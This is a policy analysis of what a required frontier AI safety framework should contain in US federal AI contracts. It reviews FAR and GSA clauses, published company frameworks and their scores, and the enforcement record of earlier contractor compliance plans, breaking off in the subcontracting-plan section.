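# What a Required Frontier Safety Framework Should Contain in Federal AI Contracts

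## Safety frameworks and how a federal contract can require one

A safety framework is an AI developer's written policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations of training compute. The risks are mainly help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and models acting outside their developer's control.

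The US federal government buys from the companies that write safety frameworks, and it could refuse to buy from a developer that has none. As of early December 2026, no standard federal contract clause appears to require one. Federal contracts already contain many other terms about AI, nearly all less than a year old, and a framework requirement would have to fit with them.

### From company policy to legal duty

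The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the developer must first do Y. Suppose tests show that a model gives someone with an undergraduate biology degree substantial help towards a biological weapon. The developer might promise not to release that model until it has working filters against such requests and has secured the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by criminal groups. The stated level of ability is called a capability threshold, and the filters and security are called mitigations. A full framework contains several such promises and sets out how the developer tests for each ability, who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, and what happens if the mitigations are not ready.

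Writing the promise early means the company decides what counts as too dangerous before it has a finished model and a launch date. But the example also shows how a framework can be weak. "Substantial help" is open to interpretation, the company runs the tests, and the company can rewrite the document.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking these promises. Legal duties came later, in the European Union's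 AI Act, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and in California's SB 53, which has required large developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026.

The large American developers already have safety frameworks, so a federal contract clause would rarely lead a company to write its first one. It could change what a framework has to contain and what the government can do when a company departs from it.

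### How a condition enters a federal contract

Federal agencies buy under a common rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and many add their own supplement. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has the GSAR. These regulations contain standard clauses, which are numbered blocks of contract text, and instructions on when to use each one. The contracting officer, the federal official with authority to sign, administer and end a contract, follows these instructions to put clauses into the solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers. The clauses then bind the company that wins the award.

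Changing the regulation normally takes a rulemaking, with a published proposal and a period for public comment. A class deviation, which is an agency-wide departure from the standard rules, is quicker because the agency can apply it first and hold the rulemaking later. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA contracting staff may use the new text immediately, must use it from a listed date, and continue using it until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. They may also add it to existing contracts, but the contractor must get something in return. Other agencies use class deviations too. The Department of Commerce (2025) issued a single deviation that gave its contracting officers revised language for FAR parts 1 through 53.

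Deviations are so common now because the government is rewriting the whole FAR to shorten it, which makes it harder to add a new condition. Under the instructions that Koses relays, agencies must minimise regulation unless it is based on a statute or executive order, is necessary for sound procurement, or matches the model text of the overhaul. The same memo allows new language if an executive order or a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, requires it. A framework clause would therefore be much easier to add if the President or OMB called for one first.

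Executive Order 14398 recently followed that path, and a deviation notice from GSA (2026) shows how it became contract text. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, created clause 52.222-90 on diversity-related discrimination by contractors. The Council prescribed the clause for commercial purchases and added it to the list of clauses that prime contractors must pass down to their subcontractors. It also provided that a contractor who fails to comply may be debarred, meaning excluded from federal contracts.

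An agency can also write a requirement into one solicitation without changing the regulation. The requirement would be for a deliverable, an item that the contractor must hand over by a set date and that the government may accept or reject. This applies to only one contract at a time, but it would let an agency try out a framework condition before anyone wrote a standard clause.

Whatever the route, the GSAR may not require a certification from a contractor unless a federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 1304, allows it. This limit would apply to a clause requiring a company executive to sign for compliance.

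### What OMB makes vendors supply

OMB memorandum M-26-04, dated December 11, 2025, sets the government-wide rule on what AI vendors must document. It carries out a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Agencies must write two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into new solicitations and orders for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

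The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter dated May 8, 2026, shows what this looks like once it reaches a contract. The letter comes with a ready-made clause. Under it, a contractor must supply and keep up to date:

- an acceptable use policy;
- documentation of the system's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and known risks, and of its data as far as the contractor can reasonably know it;
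- a data card or an equivalent account of data handling, privacy protections and security controls;
- guidance for end users.

The contractor must provide further information only if the government requests it. This includes the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour, the developer's red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) before deployment, and its monitoring afterwards for bias, drift or loss of accuracy. The contractor must verify each year that the system still complies. It must also give advance written notice of material changes to its safety policies if those changes are likely to affect the outputs the government uses.

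The memo is about ideological bias, but this clause partly overlaps with a safety framework. "Known risks" could include the risk that a model helps someone build weapons, and a red-teaming summary might well report tests for it. But the contractor only has to describe whatever adversarial testing it did, and the tests it must run concern bias and accuracy. The clause does not require it to look for dangerous capabilities, set a threshold, or hold back a model that crosses it.

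The letter's scope is also awkward for this purpose. It excludes national security systems, though it encourages their managers to apply it where practicable. For now, it also excludes the management and operating contracts under which private organisations run the department's national laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratories.

The strength of the Energy clause is its enforcement terms, which a drafter could borrow almost unchanged. The parties agree that compliance is a material requirement and a condition of payment. If the contractor falls short, the government sends a written notice and sets a period for a corrective plan. If the contractor still fails, the government may withhold payment on the affected deliverables, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation, or terminate the contract.

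### GSA clause 552.239-7001

GSA has gone further than other agencies in writing a general AI clause, and has revised the text a great deal since the first draft. It released that draft on March 6, 2026, alongside an update of the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing set of pre-negotiated contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

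That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every purchase of "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Most of its nine pages concern data. The government would own everything its staff typed in and everything the system produced. Vendors could not train models on this data and would have to keep it apart from other customers' data, restrict human access to it, and delete it when the contract ended. The draft also banned foreign AI systems, gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts the dispute behind these last two terms, in which the Pentagon had demanded use of Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes".

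On June 17, GSA published a revised clause for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The revision narrowed the clause's subject to data within LLMs and changed its title to match. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes how GSA also pulled back the sweeping licence and added protections for vendors, including a trade-secrets exception to the documentation duties and a right to written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause. GSA attributed the revisions to comments and concerns about the first draft, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that the June draft's duties would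 still extend down the whole supply chain, to model developers with no government contract.

After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final text as a class deviation at the end of September, effective October 19. Will (2026) reported the main changes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause applies when the government buys AI, and generally not when a contractor only uses AI internally. A duty to use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity replaces most of the "unbiased AI principles" language. However, contractors must still hand over documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request, as Will (2026) noted in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

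Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) notes that the deletion duty in the final text covers fine-tuned model weights and caches. A contractor must also make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a major successor model before withdrawing the old one. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

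The March draft does not require a framework on catastrophic risk. The words "catastrophic" and "frontier" do not appear in it, and "framework" appears twice. One use is a reference to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a model for system documentation. The other is in a requirement that contractors disclose whether they have modified a system to comply with a commercial framework or one from outside the US federal government. Under that draft, a vendor might have had to report changes it made to comply with California or EU rules, but it would not have needed a framework of its own. The terms that Wiley, Will and Zava describe in the final clause do not include a framework requirement either. The clause protects the government as a customer against leaks, lock-in and unreliable answers, while a safety framework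 is meant to protect everyone else as well.

Some of its terms concern safety. The contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's guardrails. The government may run automated tests of the system for "safety", among other things, and may suspend use at any time. These terms are useful, but they cover only the product that government staff use. If a company raised the capability threshold in its framework without changing that product, the seven-day notice requirement would not clearly apply. Automated tests of a deployed chatbot also cannot show how well the developer protects its model weights, or what it found when testing an unreleased model.

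Two features of the final clause would get in the way of requiring a safety framework. The first is that flowdown, the passing of contract duties to subcontractors, now depends on who handles government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is sensible for data protection but the wrong test for a safety framework, which the model's developer has to write. If an agency buys through a reseller that hosts someone else's model, the developer may never touch government data. The second is that the clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy, according to Wiley's October alert, and a safety framework is a contractor policy. A drafter would need to say which prevails when a company's framework calls for restricting a model that the contract obliges it to supply.

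### Executive Order 14409 and later proposals

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, creates a classified process, separate from procurement, for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Developers who choose to take part give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu notes that the order does not publicly define a covered model, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes adding outside assessors. As Liu describes it, the process does not depend on whether the developer has a safety framework.

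No federal rule or published proposal appears so far to make a safety framework a condition of contract. Newer federal contracting proposals address other issues. In October, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) covered calls for a government-wide rule on how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. The most obvious opportunity to add a safety framework requirement is the formal rulemaking that must follow GSA's deviation. It will include a public comment period. GSA has not given dates, but it accepts feedback through its website in the meantime.

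### The decisions a drafter faces

A drafter therefore has no federal template for the duty itself, and the companies involved already publish frameworks under other laws. What should the condition contain to give the government more than these companies already make public?

The first choice is whether to require only that a framework be published or to set minimum elements, the topics and commitments it must contain before the government accepts it. A publication-only clause needs little further drafting. Federal contractors have had to file compliance plans on other subjects for decades, and the results of those plans are some of the best evidence for making this choice.

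The main candidate sources for a framework's minimum elements are SB 53, the EU Code, NIST's guidance and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A drafter who borrows from one of them has to decide whether proof that a company meets that law or standard should count as meeting the contract condition, an approach called deemed compliance. Once the elements are chosen, the drafter can turn each one into a duty that a contracting officer can check.

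Someone then has to review the frameworks that companies submit. An adequacy review judges whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. This takes technical knowledge that few contracting officers have, so one possible reviewer is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models. A compliance review checks whether the company does what its framework says, and it depends more on evidence from inside the company. That evidence might come from periodic reports on how the company followed its framework and where it did not, backed by an executive's signed attestation. The statutory limit on certifications is relevant here too. Even with these reviews, companies can still submit boilerplate, text so general that it would fit any company or model. How likely that is depends a good deal on the choices made earlier.

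## Requiring publication only or setting minimum content

Besides requiring publication only or setting minimum content, a drafter could write a contract that only lists the topics a framework must cover. A contract could also set minimums and add outside review and regular adherence reports, in which the company explains how it followed its framework.

### Four levels of demand

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve published frameworks line by line. Its findings give a good idea of what each level would catch, for example in the protection of model weights against theft.

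If the contract requires only publication, the contracting officer checks that the document exists, is public and comes from the company that built the model. This takes minutes and adds no work for the large American developers. A framework that never mentions weight security would pass. The condition would exclude only companies with no published framework, such as Mistral, which promised one at the Seoul summit and had not published it when Stelling and colleagues wrote.

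**Listed topics.** The officer can now also check that each topic has some text under it, which still needs no technical training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists nine elements that recur across companies and could serve as the list of topics. Most developers would have little to rewrite. But xAI's August 2025 framework would have passed on weight security, even though xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which Stelling and colleagues scored at 0%.

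Under substantive minimums, the company would have to name the protection it will have in place at each capability threshold. Google DeepMind already does something similar, using a published scale from the research organisation RAND on which level 4 should stop theft by state-level attackers. The government can check that the company has made this commitment and that it is specific enough to tell whether the company has broken it.

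That check needs a technical reader. Four researchers scored the twelve frameworks for Stelling and colleagues and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, or over 8,000 per company. A procurement review could cover far fewer points, but a contracting officer could not do it alone. The main drawback for the company is that it has to commit to things it might have preferred to leave open. Some companies with few federal sales might decide not to bid.

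**Outside review and adherence reports.** The government learns whether the promised protection exists only at this level. The company has to open confidential records to a reviewer and probably pay for the work, and the government has to read the results and act on bad ones. A few companies have accepted part of this. The Emirati company G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic commits to a roughly annual outside review but limits it to procedural compliance. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so a drafter who wants that would have to write it in.

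### What the twelve frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the practice, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. A company scores higher for writing that it "will" do something than that it "may".

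Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. The answer was 54%, three times the median. (The study's abstract gives 51%, but the detailed results support the higher figure.)

| Group of criteria | Highest score | Median | Best peer practice combined |
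|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

The reasons for the totals matter more to a contract drafter than the totals themselves. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The government cannot enforce wording like this, because a company cannot breach a promise that it may do something.

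Several companies also make their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

Risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, was another weak point. Ideally it combines a probability with a severity, for example less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company stated its tolerance this way, and Meta had the highest score for setting one, at 22%. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. Without that probability, an outsider can't judge whether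 the planned safeguards are enough.

Scores were even lower for committing to search for risks not already on the companies' lists. Nine companies got 0%, and the other three got at most 10%. Companies can make this commitment, as OpenAI did when it included a workstream dedicated to finding new risk categories in its first framework.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened them without a clear explanation. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "may notify". Google DeepMind had described one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, but its next version referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".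 Both companies would still have complied with a clause that required only publication.

The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It scored documents, so a careful company that writes little scores badly, and a company that writes well can score well even if it breaks its commitments. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a summary of tests and limitations) after committing to share evaluation results. A company could also earn credit for a capability threshold that was set far too high. Scoring involved judgement, though the study published the reasons for its scores. It also discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Because the study's standard is aspirational, a score of 18% does not mean that a company manages risk 18% as well as it should.

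Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all issued new frameworks since then. The closest equivalent to a 2026 rescoring is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies under SaferAI's four headings, using evidence up to June 3. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had no framework of their own and got a D- or an F.

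These letter grades can't be converted into SaferAI's percentages, so they don't show whether frameworks improved overall. However, the Future of Life Institute reports that thresholds are still rarely quantitative, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause.

### The case for publication only

The most common argument for a light duty is that the science is too immature for the government to know what a good framework contains. The premise is well supported. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers differ on how to define thresholds, how often to test, and how much margin to leave between a test result and a threshold. If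 the government picked one answer now, it would partly be guessing.

But this is much truer of some topics than others. In the table above, the best peer practice on governance adds up to 75%, compared with 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to run risk committees and internal audits, which AI companies could adopt, whereas good methods for measuring the risk of a frontier model may not exist yet. The immaturity of the science is therefore a good reason not to dictate a numerical risk tolerance, but a poor reason to leave out who decides on a release, who can challenge the decision, or how often the company tests. Ten of the twelve companies already score at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to proceed with a model.

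Bommasani and colleagues don't conclude that publication is enough, either. They recommend "trust but verify", which means disclosure combined with independent checks.

A related worry is that fixed content would freeze poor practice. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is a good test. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy attached costly safeguards, or a pause, to each capability threshold. Anthropic concluded that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The new policy drops the pause commitment, merges two thresholds for automated AI research into one, and no longer specifies safeguards two levels ahead. By the end of April it had reached version 3.2. A federal clause that copied the 2025 thresholds would have been out of date within months.

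The procedural parts lasted much better. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive who oversees compliance), its anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and its annual outside review. A drafter could reasonably require procedures like these while letting each company set and revise its own thresholds. The risk of locking in a requirement is also smaller if it appears in a single solicitation instead of a standard clause.

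Publication-only rules can also become hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early governance choices create path dependence. If the first federal clause required only a link to a document, later drafters might well copy it.

The third argument is that companies will promise less once breaking a promise costs them money. California can already fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, and a federal contract could add termination as a penalty. A company facing these penalties would be safest writing a vague framework.

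There is some evidence for this. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and it has moved many of its more ambitious safety goals into a public roadmap that it says contains no hard commitments. But xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in August and September 2025, before California's law took effect. Anthropic mainly explained its own rewrite by saying it would fall behind if competitors did not accept the same limits, and it did not blame liability.

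According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic's compliance document covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which are not among the risk categories in its voluntary policy. It also defines large-scale harm in numbers, as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, closely following the definition in California's law. However, it applies mainly to models that outside customers use. This is one company's behaviour, but it suggests that lawyers supply specifics where the law asks for them and are cautious elsewhere.

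So the premise is plausible but unproven, and it weakens the case for requiring publication only more than the case for setting minimum content. If a contract penalises broken promises but requires none in particular, a company can avoid liability for any promise by leaving it out of its framework. A minimum limits how much companies can leave out, though they may then write nothing beyond it. To reduce that risk, an agency could reserve termination for breaches of the minimum elements and require only notice and an explanation when a company departs from its other promises.

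Williams and Freund would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a commitment it won't follow. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and its old policy contained an escape clause. Requiring a promise to pause could easily lead companies to write more escape clauses. It might be better for the minimum content to require a company to state what it will do if its safeguards are not ready, and to tell the government when that happens.

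### The case for minimums

The simplest argument for setting minimum content is that an empty framework would satisfy a clause that only requires publication. However, none of the twelve frameworks is empty. Even Cohere's, which has the lowest total, earned the top score for explaining how it prioritises the most likely and severe risks. The more realistic problem is a long, serious-looking framework in which the important promises are optional.

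Publication may discourage weak commitments somewhat, because outsiders can compare companies and embarrass the weak ones. Yet xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their commitments in public view. The record of other disclosure laws, discussed later under boilerplate, is a better guide to how well publicity works.

The case for minimums also assumes that companies can meet them. The 54% figure is encouraging, because every practice behind it already appears in some company's framework. Anthropic, for example, scored 100% for stating how often it tests, both as a fixed time interval and as an amount of added compute. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, and that gap appears to reflect choice rather than ability.

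However, 16 of the 65 top scores came from outside the five leading developers, and companies with less capable models may find it easier to promise things they will rarely have to do. Stelling and colleagues also can't say whether a practice that works at one company would work at another. The safest minimums are therefore those a leading developer has already put in writing. This rules out a numerical risk tolerance, since nobody has one.

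Political experience supports the same conclusion. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest ones failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic endorsed California's law partly because it preserves flexibility in how developers implement safety measures.

### When requiring a plan works better than prescribing outcomes

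*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sets out the older theory behind these requirements, distinguishes three ways to regulate a firm. The government can prescribe a technology, such as a particular chimney filter, or an outcome, such as a limit on chimney emissions. It can also require the firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them, which the paper calls management-based regulation.

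They conclude from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that a duty to plan works best when firms differ and the government cannot easily measure results. If results are easy to measure, it makes more sense for the government to set a limit and let firms choose how to meet it. If firms are much alike, the government can require them all to do the same thing.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement. A rule that no model may contribute to a mass-casualty attack is an outcome standard, but the government would only discover a breach after the attack. Whether frontier AI meets the condition about differences between firms is less clear. A company that releases its weights openly needs different safeguards from one that keeps them on its own servers. But there are only a few leading American developers, far fewer than food plants, and they share many methods,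 so common rules are more practical here than in the industries that Coglianese and Lazer studied.

The theory therefore supports a mixture of rules. A duty to plan suits the search for new risks and the choice of thresholds. More uniform rules could cover weight security, where published standards exist. Outcome standards might eventually suit misuse filters, because testers can measure how often they get past a filter. No company in the SaferAI study scored above 10% for stating a measurable target of that kind, so for now the government would have to set the target itself.

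Coglianese and Lazer also found that management-based regulation draws the government further into a firm's business than other kinds do, because officials have to step in at several stages and "good management" is ambiguous. Collecting and filing a plan doesn't provide that oversight. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be significant or reliable enough to be society's main approach to protecting the environment. An agency that requires a framework would still have reason to test the models it buys.

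### Setting a pass mark

Once a contract sets minimums, someone has to decide what counts as meeting them. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, offer the most developed alternative to SaferAI's percentages. They use seven criteria:

- credibility and robustness, which concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it;
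- feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which concern whether the company will follow it;
- transparency and external scrutiny, which concern whether outsiders can tell.

Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F, using 21 indicators that specify what the criteria mean. A C means that a framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement, while a D means that it satisfies the criterion only partially. Graders could use surveys, a Delphi study (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again), or an audit with access to confidential information and key staff.

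A natural pass mark would be a C on every criterion. Averaging the grades would be worse, because excellent transparency could make up for safeguards that nobody believes in, and Alaga and colleagues give the criteria no weights. Their rubric also covers whether the framework would actually work, which SaferAI's checklist does not. But they concede that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, that neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart, and that few people could grade credibly. A company that lost a contract because it got a D instead of a C would therefore have clear grounds to complain.

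A pass mark of 35% on SaferAI's totals would have excluded all twelve companies. With a lower pass mark, the result could depend on who did the grading. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts evidence from outside the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

An agency's decision to accept or reject a framework would be much easier to defend if it were based on a short list of minimum elements, each either present or absent, rather than a total score. The agency could use the Alaga rubric separately to tell a company where an accepted framework is weak and what to fix in the next version.

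## What earlier compliance-plan duties for federal contractors achieved

A list of minimum elements only matters if someone checks that companies meet them. Federal agencies have mostly done this poorly for contractors' plans on other subjects, reviewing few of them and almost never penalising anyone. The first study to separate the effect of having to write a plan from the effect of being a contractor found that the plan had no measurable effect.

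The table shows the four main duties as they stood before the current overhaul of the FAR.

| Plan | Who had to write one | Required content | Who saw it | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan (Executive Order 11246) | Non-construction contractors with 50 or more employees and a contract of at least $50,000 | Comparison of the workforce with the available labour supply, goals for groups that fell short, steps to reach them | Labor Department auditors, if they selected the site | Back pay, cancelled contracts, debarment |
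| Small-business subcontracting plan (FAR 52.219-9) | Larger businesses with a contract above $750,000 ($1.5 million for construction) and work to subcontract | Percentage goals, how the contractor will reach them, a promise to report progress | The contracting officer, before award | Damages, a poor performance rating |
| Anti-trafficking plan (FAR 52.222-50) | Contractors with more than $550,000 of work abroad, except for off-the-shelf goods | Staff awareness, a way to report abuse, rules on recruitment, wages and housing, checks on subcontractors | The contracting officer, on request | Suspended payments, termination, debarment |
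| Ethics code and internal controls (FAR 52.203-13) | Contractors with a contract above $6 million that lasts at least 120 days | A written code, training, internal controls, disclosure of suspected fraud and certain other crimes | The contractor's own employees | Debarment for knowingly failing to disclose |

An inflation adjustment in October 2025 raised the threshold for subcontracting plans to $900,000, or $2 million for construction. Anyone borrowing from these clauses should check the numbering and thresholds in the buying agency's current text.

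Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Affirmative action plans

Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take active steps towards equal opportunity. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) describes what contractors' compliance plans had to contain. A contractor compared the share of women and minorities in each job group with the share available in the labour market. If its share fell short, it had to set a goal and list practical steps towards it. It needed a separate plan for each site, written within 120 days of the start of the contract and updated every year.

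The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) oversaw about 200,000 sites. According to GAO's *Equal Employment Opportunity* (2016), it evaluated about 2% of them a year. It had no way of knowing whether the others had written a compliance plan.

Even among the selected sites, close to 85% did not submit their plan within 30 days of OFCCP's request in 2015, although they typically got advance notice and should have had the plan on file. Some had been given extensions, and a site that submitted late may still have had a plan when OFCCP asked. But a company that was using its plan could presumably have submitted it within a month.

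About 78% of the evaluations since 2010 found no violation, and about 2% found discrimination. These figures are weak evidence about contractors in general, because OFCCP selected sites neither at random nor by risk. When it found a violation, it settled 99% of the time through an agreement in which the contractor promised to fix the problem. Debarments averaged fewer than one a year. Officials told GAO they saw debarment as a last resort, partly because a debarred company no longer had to follow the rules that protected its workers.

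Of the 24 contractors that GAO interviewed, 20 used outside lawyers or consultants to understand the requirements and develop their plans. OFCCP put the cost of a new plan at $3,000 to $4,000.

### Whether the plans changed hiring

Early studies found that the order worked. Leonard's *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* compared more than 68,000 workplaces between 1974 and 1980. Minority and female employment grew faster at workplaces covered by the order, and compliance reviews seemed to help even though OFCCP targeted them badly.

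Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used data from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces as they came under the order and as they left it. Five years after a workplace first came under the order, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the order no longer covered the workplace. Miller argues that the order pushed employers to get better at screening applicants, and that they kept the better methods. The American Economic Association (2017) cautions that this is hard to confirm because researchers can see little of how companies hire.

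Fidan Ana Kurtulus's 2016 study, which covers 1973 to 2003, also found gains for Black workers, but their size is less clear. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, puts them at less than 0.1 percentage points and says they disappeared as soon as four years after a firm became a contractor. But Kurtulus reports that the gains lasted even after firms stopped contracting. Part of the disagreement with Miller is about which firms to compare. If the effect outlasts the contract, comparing current contractors with all other firms will miss the gains at former contractors.

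None of these studies can separate the effect of the plan from the other effects of winning a federal contract. Along with the duty to write a plan, a contractor faces a ban on discrimination and some risk of an audit, and it gains money to hire people and a reason to keep the government happy. Miller found that the gains continued after coverage ended, which makes fear of an audit a less likely explanation. But a former contractor may still want to keep the government happy so that it can win the next contract.

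*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022) uses employment records from 19 states between 2001 and 2014 to compare contractors on either side of a $50,000 contract threshold. Those just below it had to follow the order's basic rules against discrimination, but only those at or above it had to write a plan. The comparison removes most of the effect of simply being a contractor from the estimated effect of the plan.

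The plan had no detectable effect on the make-up of the workforce or of new hires. The largest estimated change in the Black share of employees was a fall of 0.06 percentage points from 8.6%, with a standard error as large as the estimate. This figure comes from the draft's coefficients because its percentage conversions appear to be wrong. Contract values also didn't cluster just under $50,000, so companies either didn't know about the plan duty or didn't find it costly enough to avoid.

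Amano-Patiño and colleagues found no significant effect of the order even at firms that fell well short of their benchmarks, which is evidence against the explanation that companies had already met their targets by then. Audits made no detectable difference either, but that result is less reliable because it assumes that audits were random from the firm's point of view, whereas GAO describes the selection as nonrandom.

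The order seems to have had more effect when enforcement was stronger. Leonard later found that the gains of the 1970s disappeared in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration cut audits and largely stopped imposing penalties, according to Amano-Patiño and colleagues. The gains Miller found came mostly after enforcement recovered. OFCCP then lost 28% of its staff between 2001 and 2010, which falls within the period of the null results. Labour markets and hiring methods also changed over those decades, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Nobody has compared a well-enforced plan with equally strong enforcement and no plan.

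The 2022 study is a working draft, and it excludes firms with contracts of $10 million or more because the government reviewed those firms before signing. It therefore does not test whether review before signing worked, although that arrangement is the closest to a framework condition in AI contracts.

### Subcontracting plans

On paper, the subcontracting plan is much stronger. It contains numerical goals, the contracting officer reviews it before award, and it becomes part of the contract. For a plan tied to a single contract, the contractor reports progress twice a year, and the officer must accept or reject each report. A contractor that doesn't make a good-faith effort to follow the plan owes damages.

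Contracting officers carried out their duties fairly well before award but much less well afterward. GAO's *Small Business Subcontracting* (2020) examined 26 contracts with subcontracting plans at four agencies and found evidence that officers had reviewed 25 of the plans. After award, required reports were missing for 14 of the 26 contracts. On nine of the 21 contracts that required contractors to report against their goals, officers accepted reports with goals that were wrong or that conflicted with the plan without explanation.

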